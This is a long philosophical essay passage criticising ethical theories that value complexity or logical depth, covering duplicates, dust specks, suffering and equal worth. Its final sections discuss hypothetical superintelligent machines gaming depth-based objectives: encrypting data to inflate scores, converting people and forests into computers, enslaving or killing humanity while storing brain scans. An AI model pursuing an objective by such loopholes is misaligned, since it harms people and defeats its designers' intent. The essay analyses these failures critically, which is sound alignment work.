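Logical depth is uncomputable, so we can rarely be sure of an object's exact score. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable too, yet approximations of it have practical applications such as spam filtering. They hope for similar tools for depth. But depth is harder to approximate. Every compressed file gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, so a better compressor can only improve the estimate. A shorter program for an object may raise or lower the estimate of its depth, because the new program could be slower or faster than the old one.

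According to Bennett, we can prove with enormous effort that a deep object is deep, but we can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. An archivist could therefore never prove that a box of papers was worthless. Zenil worries that the result will be inaction. He also complains that a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying that nobody can foresee how depth will increase, which he compares to religious appeals to an unseen plan. He says that even whether to kill a neighbour has no clear answer, because the killing may or may not increase depth. Vidal and Delahaye would say that the killing destroys a person of very high depth, but their own third imperative requires them to also consider everything the neighbour might have gone on to build or destroy.

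Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) nevertheless tried to estimate depth in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* by measuring how long a computer took to decompress 56 black-and-white pictures. Each picture was 600 by 600 pixels, and the subjects included faces, engines, handwriting, microprocessors, fractals, random dots and plain surfaces. The researchers compressed each picture in the PNG format, then shrank the files further with two other programs. To reduce timing errors, they turned off other processes, cleared the memory cache and averaged at least 30 runs, with the pictures in a different order each time.

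The pictures fell into eight groups with clearly different decompression times. Pictures of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals were in the slowest group, random-looking pictures were in the second fastest, and plain ones were in the fastest. Ranking the pictures by file size instead put random-looking ones near the top, and the researchers found no significant correlation between file size and decompression time. A picture and its negative had similar decompression times, as they should.

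Zenil and colleagues conclude that the times agree with intuitions about complexity. But they chose the pictures by hand, partly to include some they already considered highly complex, and judged the result by their own intuitions. The high ranking of fractals is also awkward, since Bennett notes that simple processes can produce self-similar patterns quickly. The slowest picture took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, although a face is the result of billions of years of evolution and a plain surface is not.

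In another of their tests, the same wall scored higher when photographed from far away than from close up. This is a serious limitation for an ethics that gives value to objects, because a wall's value shouldn't depend on how far away the camera is. A badly designed format could also take hours to unpack a shallow picture, so decompression time isn't a lower bound on logical depth, although the researchers describe it as one. They suggest using several compressors and ranking one picture above another only if all of them agree, which would make the ranking more reliable but leave some pairs unranked.

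Gaucherel took a more direct approach in *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth*. He used Daisyworld, a family of simulations of a planet whose daisies help regulate its temperature. His method is to identify the shortest program that models the system, run it (several times if it involves chance), and record how long it takes. More realistic versions of Daisyworld had higher scores, which he says fits our intuitions about complex systems.

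This is a fairly weak test, because adding realistic processes to a simulation usually makes it slower. It also measures the model rather than the ecosystem. If two ecologists simulated the same forest, one tracking every leaf and the other only the number of trees, their programs would have very different running times. Gaucherel's method requires the shortest adequate program, but we have no general way to know that we have found it, and someone has to decide how much detail is adequate.

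### Smaller roles for depth

Zenil doesn't reject depth altogether. He thinks it may explain why people hoard things and why societies fund museums and space programmes instead of giving the money to the poor. He proposes a "hybrid" ethics in which increasing depth is at most a general, long-term guide, and people make immediate decisions by rules such as minimising unnecessary pain, whose consequences they can predict in their heads or with computer simulations. Based on his own judgement rather than a test, he rates this approach as strong both at explaining what we do and at telling us what to do, and maximising depth as medium at the first and weak at the second.

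The hybrid gives a clear answer about torturing an animal, which Zenil thinks depth alone can't do. But it doesn't resolve conflicts between the long-term guide and the immediate rule. If a city can pay for either a new archive or a pain clinic, for example, the archive may add more depth while the clinic prevents more suffering. Zenil says that a good framework should work at every scale, but he doesn't explain how to weigh depth against pain. His approach also no longer explains all value by one property, since the badness of pain doesn't depend on its effect on complexity.

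Brown and Ventura (2022), in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, apply depth to ethical systems instead of to the things that those systems tell us to value. They study how computers could create new ethical principles and apply them. In their view, a short set of principles may be better if distilling it took a great deal of thought or computation. Once the work is done, a judge should be able to settle most cases quickly. If C is a legal code, C′ the commentary on it and D the evidence in a case, they want

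K(O, J | C, C′, D)

to be small, where O is the outcome and J its justification. This is the length of the shortest program that produces the verdict and the reasons for it when given the code, the commentary and the evidence. A code that makes judges write long, tortuous opinions about simple thefts would do badly.

Brown and Ventura say that such measures aren't enough. An instruction to kill everyone who opposes us is short and easy to apply, and in their view a beautiful argument for a monstrous conclusion has no value. Requiring evidence of serious thought would exclude the crudest slogans, but not a compact and efficient legal code that a tyrant's lawyers spent years writing. Brown and Ventura therefore hold that we must also judge an ethical system by the outcomes of its decisions and by whether objective observers agree with them. Depth can't be the standard for judging those outcomes,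 because that standard has to reject systems that are deep and terrible.

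## How does complexity count copies and crowds?

Most choices affect more than one thing, so a complexity theorist has to score collections as well as single objects. A collection usually scores less than the sum of its members' scores. In Bennett's example, someone drops a bacterium into a bottle of sterile nutrient. One bacterium seems much more complex than none, but the descendants that soon fill the bottle seem only slightly more complex than the first bacterium alone.

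This feature appeals to people who dislike repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a world of very good and very different lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The world of copies has more total welfare, but MacAskill thinks it is worse.

In *Complexity based moral values*, probably written in 2012, Dmytry proposed that we join the descriptions of all the people into one long description and measure its complexity, instead of adding up their welfare. Joining here works as it does with text, where "2" and "2" give "22", not 4. When the descriptions have little in common, the result is close to the sum of their separate complexities, and the more they overlap, the further it falls below that sum. Dmytry thinks our moral intuitions also stop being additive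 when we consider copies of a person that were identical until a few minutes ago.

### Near-copies and exact copies

For Kolmogorov complexity, the rule for two objects is approximately

K(a, b) ≈ K(a) + K(b) − I(a : b),

where I(a : b) is the information they share. Suppose two people have 100 units of complexity each and share 99 of them. Together they have 100 + 100 − 99 = 101 units, not 200. If n people all share the same 99 units and each has one unit of their own, the total is 99 + n. A village of 1,000 people then scores 1,099, whereas adding up their separate scores would give 100,000.

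By this arithmetic, how much a person contributes depends on who else is alive. If two such people die one after the other, the first death removes 1 unit and the second removes 100. This is a sensible way to value the last two copies of a book, but most people would say the two deaths were equally bad.

Exact copies add even less. A program can contain one description and the number of copies to print, so

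K(n copies of x) ≤ K(x) + log₂ n + a smaller term.

Describing a billion copies takes only about 30 bits more than describing one, plus the smaller term. Extra copies can lower the score, because round numbers are easier to describe. A world with exactly 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a happy person is simpler than a world with slightly fewer, if the smaller number has no pattern. On this measure of value, creating the additional happy people makes the world worse.

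### Torture and dust specks

Dmytry applied the idea to Yudkowsky's famous dilemma of whether to let one person be tortured for 50 years or put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky argued we should choose the torture, because the tiny harms add up to more. Dmytry thinks the long torture of a conscious being can easily be more complex than even an infinite number of specks, which would support the more common answer of choosing the specks.

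The log₂ n limit doesn't establish this, since the logarithm of 3^^^3 is still a tower of exponents, with one layer fewer. Identical specks score low because their number has a short description, "3^^^3". If the number of victims were about as large but had no pattern, writing it down would take far more bits than describing the torture, so the right choice would depend on whether the number had a short description.

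Real specks also land in different places. Suppose a full record of the torture takes 10⁴⁰ bits and the position of each speck takes 10 bits. Then 10³⁹ specks match the torture, and 3^^^3 is vastly more. Dmytry replied to a similar objection that we mentally compress random data into "random data" because we don't care about its exact content. This makes the measure more like effective complexity, so somebody has to decide which details to ignore. By Dmytry's rule, fifty years of unvarying pain might also be hardly worse than a minute of it, because it is as repetitive as a string of zeros.

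Another LessWrong post, *3^^^3 holes and <10^(3×10^31) pigeons (or vice versa)*, points out that there can't be 3^^^3 different people. A being with 10³⁰ parts, each of which can be in 10³⁰ states, has

(10³⁰)^(10³⁰) = 10^(3 × 10³¹)

possible states in all. Most of the 3^^^3 victims must therefore be exact copies of other victims, with exactly the same experiences. We have to decide whether to count copies before we can say how much harm the specks do.

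However, one argument for Yudkowsky's answer works with far fewer people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, starts with one person in water at 200 degrees. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, worse still for 10,000 to be in water at 199.98 degrees, and so on until a vast crowd is only mildly uncomfortable. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the crowd's mild discomfort is worse than one person's agony.

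The bathers in this argument could all be different, so a complexity theorist can't block it by saying that the later crowds consist of duplicates. If the temperatures are in Fahrenheit and the last bath is at 110 degrees, there are 9,000 steps, and the last crowd has 100⁹⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people, a minute fraction of the number of possible beings. If each bather adds one unit, the total of 99 + n grows about a hundredfold at every step after the second. The theorist then reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky, unless they ignore what makes each bather different.

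Bentham's Bulldog also considers the suggestion that each additional speck is half as bad as the one before, so that even infinitely many are only twice as bad as one. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the badness of a speck in my eye can't depend on what is happening to eyes in distant galaxies. A defender of discounting could answer that the speck is just as bad for me, and only adds less to the badness of the whole world. But a nurse who accepted this would have less reason to treat a patient after learning that many others had the same complaint.

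### Why depth neglects crowds

Logical depth gives different results because the longest computation dominates the total. Suppose a city has one cathedral that takes 10¹⁵ steps to compute from its shortest description, and a million houses, all different, that take 10⁶ steps each. Computing the whole city takes

10¹⁵ + 1,000,000 × 10⁶ = 1.001 × 10¹⁵

steps, so the houses add only 0.1 per cent. Someone who wanted to preserve depth would let all the houses burn to save the cathedral. Kolmogorov complexity could favour the houses. If the cathedral took 10 million bits to describe and each house had 1,000 bits of its own, the houses together would have a hundred times as much information as the cathedral.

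The same arithmetic applies to people, who share a long evolutionary history. Suppose that simulating human evolution takes 10⁴⁰ steps and simulating one person's life takes 10²⁵ more. A program needs to simulate evolution only once, so eight billion lives add 8 × 10³⁴ steps, which is 0.0008 per cent of the steps for evolution. If a plague killed everyone but one person, the depth of humanity would hardly change. These figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever evolution takes far more computation than all the lives put together.

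Vidal and Delahaye say that two identical books in a library have almost the same value as one. Depth gives nearly the same result for small numbers of copies, but it also counts the time a computer needs to print them. A billion copies of a million-bit book take 10¹⁵ steps to write out, as many as the cathedral takes to compute. Writing out 3^^^3 dust specks would take at least 3^^^3 steps, so depth would make the specks far worse than the torture. To avoid this, we would have to subtract the printing time.

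A collection can also be much deeper than its parts. Bennett's example starts with a deep string x and a random string r of the same length. A third string, y, has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Both r and y are almost certainly shallow, but together they are deep, because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. Cryptographers encrypt messages this way, with r as the key and y as the encrypted text. If the key to the last copy of a great novel is on one ship and the encrypted text is on another, neither cargo has much depth, but losing either ship means losing the novel. Here, measuring the depth of the two cargoes together gives a better answer than adding up their separate scores.

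### Five ways to distribute complexity

Vidal and Delahaye ask how we should spread organized complexity around. They imagine dividing the universe into components C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which might be people, countries or planets, and list five possible goals, where LD stands for logical depth:

- **Global:** maximise LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), the depth of all the components taken together.
- **Additive:** maximise LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ).
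- **Egalitarian:** maximise the smallest of LD(C₁), …, LD(Cₙ).
- **Elitist:** maximise the largest of LD(C₁), …, LD(Cₙ).
- **Nashian:** maximise LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ).

Suppose a government has five plans for stocking the archives of two towns. In plan 2, everything in the second archive is a copy of something in the first, and in plan 3 the archives are identical. In the other three plans, the archives have nothing in common. The table gives depths in trillions of steps, ignoring printing time, with the best score for each goal in bold.

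| Plan | Archives | Global | Additive | Egalitarian | Elitist | Nashian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 and 3 | **18** | 18 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 15 and 4 | 15 | **19** | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 3 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 14 | **7** | 7 | 49 |
| 4 | 16 and 1 | 17 | 17 | 1 | **16** | 16 |
| 5 | 11 and 6 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 11 | **66** |

Each goal leads to a different plan. Vidal and Delahaye think each has arguments in its favour, and that any theory with a measure of value faces the same choice, including one that aims at happiness. This is a fair reason to leave the choice open, but the choice determines much of what their ethics recommends. If the capital has every book in a village's only library, burning that library is still bad under the egalitarian goal but hardly matters under the global one, except that the villagers may have been using the books to create something new.

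All the goals except the global one also depend on where we draw the boundaries. If the two towns in plan 2 merged their archives, the additive score would fall from 19 to 15 even though no documents were lost. The additive goal also rewards photocopying, since a copy of the deepest archive counts in full wherever it goes. The global goal avoids both problems, but it is almost the same as the elitist goal when one component is far deeper than the rest, as the cathedral was.

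### Are strangers like repeat screenings?

Dmytry later recommended an earlier post by Wei Dai as a better explanation of the idea. Wei Dai asks how much you would pay to see a typical film once and to see it 100 times, then how much you would pay to save one stranger's life and to save 100. Few people would pay a hundred times as much in either case. Yudkowsky thinks our boredom with the film is something to treasure, but that our response to the strangers, known as scope insensitivity, is a mistake. Wei Dai asks what justifies the difference. We can't say that lives matter because saving them feels good, since watching a good film feels good too. Wei Dai guesses that careful reflection would make us more empathetic, but that we still wouldn't value lives in strict proportion to their number.

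The obvious reply is that the film is the same each time, while the strangers are different people. A viewer is bored by the hundredth screening because they remember the other ninety-nine. A rescuer might also be bored by the hundredth rescue, but the person being rescued still has only one life to lose.

Combined complexity wouldn't justify scope insensitivity anyway. If n people have a combined complexity of 99 + n units, saving 100 people out of eight billion preserves 100 units, a hundred times as much as saving one. The discount for similarity reduces the value of each life by the same amount for the first person saved as for the hundredth.

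### Does a second identical mind matter?

Discounting duplicates is hardest to defend when the duplicate is a second person in pain. A patient's burnt hand doesn't hurt any less because someone else has an identical burn, whereas a reader who loses one copy of a book can borrow another.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or only one, which he calls Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would seem to be no moral objection to it. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we did could then cause or prevent any experience, because every experience would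 exist regardless.

Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, Zuboff. Zuboff imagined surgeons gradually swapping the parts of two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. You never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about which brain is where.

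The LessWrong post about 3^^^3 offers a better objection. Imagine a computer whose chips each have two identical layers with a thin insulator between them. If it runs a mind, we might count two minds. But if we remove the insulator, which was serving no purpose, we have a single computer with thicker wires, and it seems absurd to count its mind twice. Bostrom, who had already discussed a similar case, thinks the insulator does make the difference, because only with it could the two halves respond separately to different inputs. He also argues that some systems with imperfect insulation could have a fractional number of experiences.

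A defender of discounting can accept that there are two experiences but deny that they have twice the value of one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we live in a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running. The operators are short of money and can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. On average one copy survives either way, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers the certain option and expects most people to agree, on the grounds that extra copies add little as long as one survives.

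But people might prefer the certain option only because it rules out extinction. We could test this by asking about 100 different worlds. Anyone who would still rather save one for certain isn't discounting copies. One commenter suggested that indifference would seem more reasonable if somebody else were sure to keep another 50 copies running, and concluded that it is "counterintuitive but not wrong". Wei Dai's example also concerns lives that people want to continue. If the servers were running 100 copies of a torture chamber, a steep discount would imply that switching off 99 of them achieved almost nothing.

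MacAskill's view is a compromise. Extra copies of an experience add less and less value, up to a ceiling, but the decline starts very late. One of the formulas MacAskill suggests is

value = x / (1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10),

where x is the amount of welfare in copies of one kind, as a fraction of the ceiling. If the ceiling were equal to a trillion lives, half a trillion copies would lose only about one part in 10,000 of their combined value. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, says that a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first. We can therefore value variety without saying, as the Kolmogorov arithmetic implies, that the second copy of a person is worth a bit or two.

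Suffering remains a problem even for this gentler discount. MacAskill thinks a hell with many kinds of torment is worse than one with the same number of identical victims, though he is less confident of this than of the parallel claim about good lives. If the badness of suffering also has a ceiling, then adding a great deal more of one kind of agony makes almost no difference in a world that already contains enough of it. It could even be right to add it in exchange for one life barely worth living. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. The problem arises in his theory only when there are astronomical numbers of near-identical victims, whereas it arises with the second victim if harm is measured by the complexity of a combined description.

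## Which moral judgements do complexity rankings contradict?

Suffering is a problem for complexity theories even when only one person suffers. Imagine a woman with a few days to live and severe pain from cancer in her bones. She has said her goodbyes, and morphine would let her doze until she dies. Nearly everyone thinks her nurse should give it to her. But the morphine won't preserve any complex structure, because her illness will destroy her brain within the week, and she won't use the relief to create anything. If complexity were the only good, the nurse would have no obvious reason to help.

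Vidal and Delahaye treat pleasure and pain as important only because of their connection with complexity. They say both evolved to ensure survival and reproduction, which preserves the complexity of organisms. Stress makes people less fit, whereas happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. On this view, hurting someone is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structure. These are good reasons to prevent much pain, such as that of a child who can't concentrate at school because she is beaten. But they don't apply to the dying woman, whose pain no longer protects her from anything and still matters just as much.

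Vidal and Delahaye could say that everyone lives a fuller life in a society whose hospitals relieve pain, because people can make plans without dreading how they will die. That may well be true, but then the nurse's reason for giving the woman morphine is that it benefits other people, when it should be that the woman is in pain.

Adding structure to suffering doesn't improve it either. One prisoner might have a dull toothache for a month, while guards spend that month tormenting another. They use his diary to forge letters from his children, and time each letter to undo the comfort of the last. His misery has a much richer structure than the toothache, since his memories, hopes and false beliefs all affect one another. If structure made an experience better, his month would be better than the other prisoner's in at least one way, but it isn't.

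*Complexity based moral values* suggests a way to avoid this problem. Dmytry counts a long torture as more serious than countless dust specks because it is more complex. On this approach, an experience's complexity determines how much it counts, and its pleasantness or painfulness determines whether it counts for or against. This correctly makes the forged letters worse than the toothache. But it may wrongly make a dinner guest's complex embarrassment at accidentally insulting the host worse than a scald from a kettle, which is a much simpler experience. The approach also treats pleasure and pain as basic, so it no longer explains all value by complexity.

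### Equal worth

People differ in their knowledge, their skills and probably in how intricately their brains are organised. Vidal and Delahaye concede that a strict application of their ethics would "at first sight" give a genius more value than an average person. They answer that we generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would seem to create serious social and political difficulties. They think regarding everyone as having equal rights is the solution most compatible with democracy, and hence with "global social efficiency".

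Their theory supports part of this answer. Its third imperative is to promote whatever preserves and augments complexity, so if societies with equal rights have more science and fewer civil wars, the theory justifies equal rights for the same reason it justifies a library's security system. But equal rights do not imply equal worth. A courier may insure every parcel for the same amount without believing the contents are equally valuable, because opening them all would cost too much.

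The difference matters when a choice has no social effects. Suppose a brilliant retired mathematician and a kitchen porter are drowning, and a sailor can reach only one of them. Nobody will learn what the sailor did, so democracy is not at stake. The theory implies that the sailor should save the mathematician, but most people would think it fairer to toss a coin. Vidal and Delahaye can't easily dismiss this opinion as a prejudice, because they include equality among the values that a universal ethics ought to justify.

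Efficiency also does not reliably protect people who contribute little to it. Someone in the last stages of dementia has lost a great deal of structure and will not add to anyone else's. If a society could fund more research by neglecting such patients, an argument from efficiency might favour doing so. Vidal and Delahaye's egalitarian goal of raising the lowest complexity score does not protect these patients either, because if only living people are scored, letting the person with the lowest score die is one way to raise the minimum.

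A better reply uses logical depth. By the invented figures in the example of the plague, simulating human evolution takes 10⁴⁰ steps and simulating one person's life takes 10²⁵ more. The mathematician and the porter would then be nearly equal, differing by at most one part in 10¹⁵. But chimpanzees and head lice also descend from about four billion years of evolution. If ancestry accounts for nearly all of a creature's depth, a human being may be barely deeper than a chimpanzee, and perhaps not much deeper than a louse. A theorist could remove the shared ancestry by measuring depth relative to the human genome, but then only the differences between individuals would count, and the mathematician would again rank well above the porter.

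It might be simpler to say that everyone above a certain level of complexity has the same worth. The theorist would then have to explain why more complexity stops mattering in people but still matters in books and forests. A natural explanation is that people matter because their lives can go well or badly for them, and this reason has little to do with how complex they are.

### Parasites and secret police

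The guinea worm grows to about a metre long inside a person's body and comes out slowly through a burning blister. It disables people for weeks but rarely kills them. Health workers have reduced the number of human cases from millions a year in the 1980s to a handful, so the worm is now close to extinction. Vidal and Delahaye give special importance to endangered species because nobody could recover their complexity once they were extinct. This seems to imply that we should protect the last guinea worms as we protect the last condors.

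*Measuring Complexity* compares a condor with a cow to explain why these rankings go wrong. The two are about equally deep, but a billion other cows carry nearly the same DNA, so the last condor would cost far more to replace. Someone who wants a meal or a jacket would still be better off with the cow. The essay concludes that depth measures cost, and that being expensive doesn't by itself make something valuable. For example, the last guinea worm would also be extraordinarily expensive to replace, but nobody would want to replace it.

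Vidal and Delahaye have a good reply, even without a restriction like Solis's "net positive" clause. Scientists could record the worm's genome, freeze some specimens and then eradicate the worm. That would preserve most of its depth and free people to farm and study. The theory can therefore support the right policy. But it also implies that if the freezer broke down and the records were lost, the loss would be on the scale of losing the condor.

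They also consider whether we must respect a murderer, who is as complex as anyone else. They reply that we must consider more than the individual. The murderer has destroyed one complex being and endangers others, but an execution would destroy another, so a society should try to preserve both itself and the murderer. This answer is humane, and it works because murderers usually destroy more than they create.

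That reply does not help when two alternatives destroy the same amount. Consider two regimes that each imprison 10,000 innocent people for the same length of time. The first sends out drunken soldiers to seize whoever they find. The second uses informers, a cross-referenced card index and special courts with their own case law. Because the prisoners suffer equally, a complexity theorist has to rank the second regime higher for its intricate institution. The organisation counts as a good feature, as it does for the concentration camps under Nozick's theory, but most people see nothing good in it.

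Well-organised persecution usually does more damage in the long run, as a defender could point out, but this is irrelevant if the damage is equal. A defender could also point out that people preserve the records of such institutions. When the East German regime was collapsing, crowds occupied the offices of the secret police to stop officers destroying the files. The crowds wanted evidence of what the police had done to them, so much cruder records would have served them just as well if they had contained the same names.

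### Simple pleasures

Some pleasant experiences have hardly any structure, such as a warm bath, a glass of water after a long walk, or whatever a dog feels when it lies in the sun. Vidal and Delahaye deny that our tastes always follow complexity. They say that someone may prefer an airport novel to a demanding one by a Nobel laureate, yet choose to keep the laureate's if they had to destroy the last copy of one or the other. They add that reading only the easiest novels might not be the best choice ethically. Both points are plausible, but they concern which books to keep and how to spend a life, and an afternoon with an airport novel can still be good while it lasts.

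Dmytry says that "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's pleasure centre through a wire, is so revolting because it is simple and banal. But the warmth of a bath is also a simple, steady stimulus. If the bath is acceptable because its warmth passes through an intricate nervous system, then wireheading should be acceptable too, because the current passes through the same system. A commenter on *Complexity based moral values* asked whether we should be happier for someone absorbed in an intricate hobby than for someone with Down's syndrome who was just always happy. The question is a good test of the theory because most people would be glad for both and see no reason to rank them.

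### Can complexity be one value among several?

A theorist could answer many of these cases by adopting the modest form of the theory, in which complexity is one good among several. The morphine is then worth giving because it relieves pain, and the bath is good because it is pleasant. Equal worth is harder for this form of the theory to preserve. If the mathematician and the porter have the same worth as persons, and complexity also has some value, then the mathematician still ranks higher for being more complex. The card index also still counts in the second regime's favour.

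To avoid this, the theorist could add conditions, such as that complexity has no bearing on which person to save and no value when it serves persecution. Conditions like these are normal in ethics. We admire a surgeon's skill with a knife, for example, but we don't think a torturer's skill makes the torture any less bad. But to apply the condition about persecution, we need to know what counts as persecution, and we can't learn that by measuring complexity.

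The theorist also has to put complexity on the same scale as other goods. If a cathedral with a depth of 10¹⁵ steps counts for as much as a million hours of happiness, and value is proportional to depth, then human evolution, with 10⁴⁰ steps, counts for 10³¹ hours. All the people who have ever lived have had fewer than 10¹⁷ hours of life in total, so their happiness would be negligible by comparison. Using the logarithm of depth makes the numbers manageable, but humanity then scores 40 and the cathedral 15, so humanity is worth less than three cathedrals.

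### What would have the most complexity?

Vidal and Delahaye suggest that it may be possible and desirable to use the rise of organized complexity as the "utility function" of a utilitarian theory, meaning the quantity that right actions increase as much as possible. It is therefore fair to ask what the greatest possible amount would look like. Yudkowsky explains in *Unforeseen maximum* that a person who proposes a goal usually considers a few ways to achieve it and finds the best of them attractive, but may never think of an unattractive option that achieves the goal even better.

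Yudkowsky's example is a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. Schmidhuber proposed that a machine should aim to keep improving its compression of what it perceives, and expected this goal to lead it to do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the machine would achieve this goal better by building a device that encrypts regular streams of 0s and 1s and then reveals the key. A million encrypted zeros look random and take about a million bits to store until the machine gets the key, which lets it replace them with a short description. The machine can repeat this saving of almost a million bits any number of times without doing science or creating art.

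If complexity means entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, hot or random things score highest. One reply in the discussion of *Complexity based moral values* says that the way to maximise a person's complexity, taken at face value, would be to heat them to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole. Replacing every letter in a library's books with a random one would more than double the library's Kolmogorov complexity, because a good compression program can store English prose in less than two bits per letter, whereas a random letter takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Free energy has a similar problem, since a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body, as Bennett points out.

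Logical depth gives low scores to heat and noise. But it measures what Bennett, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, calls "number-crunching", and the most direct way to increase it is to do more computation. If human evolution takes 10⁴⁰ steps to simulate, a machine could run for 10⁴¹ steps to solve a board game that has no shortcut, and store the answers. The record would be ten times as deep as humanity, even if nobody were alive to read it. A machine built to produce as much depth as possible would have good reason to turn farms, forests and people into more computers.

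Vidal and Delahaye's imperative to preserve existing complexity doesn't reliably protect people, because they don't give it priority. When they discuss the murderer, they say that preserving complexity may sometimes be less important than augmenting it or promoting what augments it. People's ability to create complexity isn't enough either, since it protects them only while they create it better than whatever could replace them.

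### Depth relative to humanity

In September 2014, the LessWrong contributor sbenthall tried to solve this problem by measuring how much of the future's depth comes from us. The first post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, asks what goal we should give a "supercontroller", an imaginary machine that is arbitrarily good at achieving whatever goal it has. sbenthall wanted to prevent the machine from wiping out humanity, and left designing a utopia for later.

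The proposal was to maximise

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u).

Here u is a description of the universe at some future time, and h is a description of humanity when the machine receives its goal, including our DNA, brains, culture and technology. D(u) is the logical depth of the universe, and D(u/h) is its depth relative to humanity, roughly the time a computer needs to produce u if it already has h. The numerator was meant to reward interesting futures that build on human history, and the denominator to penalise computation unrelated to us.

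A commenter called Manfred asked why the machine wouldn't overwrite people's brains with a program for solving satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. sbenthall replied that this would increase D(u), which is in the denominator. But overwriting people's brains would also increase D(u/h), because knowing about humanity doesn't help solve the puzzles. If the two are equal, f is 1. A future that continues human history scores less than 1, because a computer that already has h can skip all the work of producing it. The future without us therefore gets the higher score.

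Manfred also described a way to push the score above 1. The machine could work out something very deep and encrypt it, with information about humanity as the key. The result would look like noise, and so be shallow, to anyone without h, but it would be deep to anyone who had it. sbenthall objected that h is itself deep, unlike a random key, but admitted that the formula was wrong. An attempted repair, (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u), had not helped either. The next suggestion was close to the opposite of the original, and a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, adopted it:

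g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h).

This is the computing time we save by knowing h. sbenthall compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life carries on for a few thousand years. In the other, the Earth is covered in crystals that make self-replicating machines. Knowing about humanity saves a lot of time in computing the first future and almost none in computing the second, so g ranks the first higher.

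The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate g's other rankings. In it, h takes 60 units of time to compute, and every future except the last involves enough further work to bring its total to 100. The totals leave out the time needed to copy data.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | D(u/h) / D(u) | D(u) − D(u/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Puzzle-solving machines replace people | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
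| People work as parts of a puzzle-solving machine | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Data made by repeatedly hashing h fills the universe | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A hard drive stores h, and nobody is left alive | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The new formula rejects the puzzle-solving machines, but it ranks the other four futures equally. It also can't rank anything above those four if we accept sbenthall's rough estimate that knowing h never saves more time than computing h takes.

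Manfred also raised the third future as an objection to the first formula. People can follow the instructions of a computer program by hand, so the machine could enslave them as "cogs" in a vast calculation. sbenthall replied that the depth of the calculation's answers would depend little on humanity, and contrasted this world with a "Montessori World" where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ in depth. sbenthall is right about the answers, but the slaves are still people, and knowing h makes slaves just as easy to compute as artists.

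A commenter on the second post raised the hashing objection. A hash function scrambles data into a short block that looks random. The commenter said that the machine would hash h over and over and fill the universe with the results, which would be much easier to compute with h than without it but would preserve nothing interesting about people. sbenthall answered that hashing h once and copying the result everywhere would give the universe only limited depth, and that a lot depends on whether the hashed data are truly random. A single block is shallow, because a short program can contain it and print it. But the machine could make each new block by hashing the whole of h together with the previous block. If the blocks contain far more data in total than h, the shortest way to produce them is presumably to compute h first and then do all the hashing, so they are deep.

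Another critic imagined the machine scanning everyone's brain, storing the data in a secure vault and killing everyone. sbenthall replied that if this protected humanity from disasters until later, it would be like freezing sick people until doctors find a cure, and would still count as maintaining human existence. That might be true if the machine were going to revive people, but the formula doesn't reward it for doing so, because the vault already has the maximum score.

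A commenter called Randaly worried about futures in which people survive but lose their freedom. To keep D(u/h) low, the machine has to make the universe easy to compute from a description of present-day humanity, and human freedom might make that harder. People could end up drugged in pods, watching an endless stream of selected videos. sbenthall replied that choices are among the most computationally complex things people do, so a machine that valued depth would have us go on making them. But if our choices after the machine takes over require a lot of new computation, they add as much to D(u/h) as to D(u), and the difference between the two stays the same.

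Pain is also a problem for complexity rankings. One critic of the first proposal asked why it would rank a future in which the critic stubs a toe below one without the injury. The critic also feared that people might create the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them. sbenthall thought the toe was irrelevant, since the formula was only meant to preserve human existence. The critic answered that ranking two futures is much easier than ranking one against everything a powerful and inventive machine might produce, so we should be suspicious of a formula that can't do the easier task. sbenthall disagreed about which task is easier, since people stub their toes all the time and humanity continues to exist.

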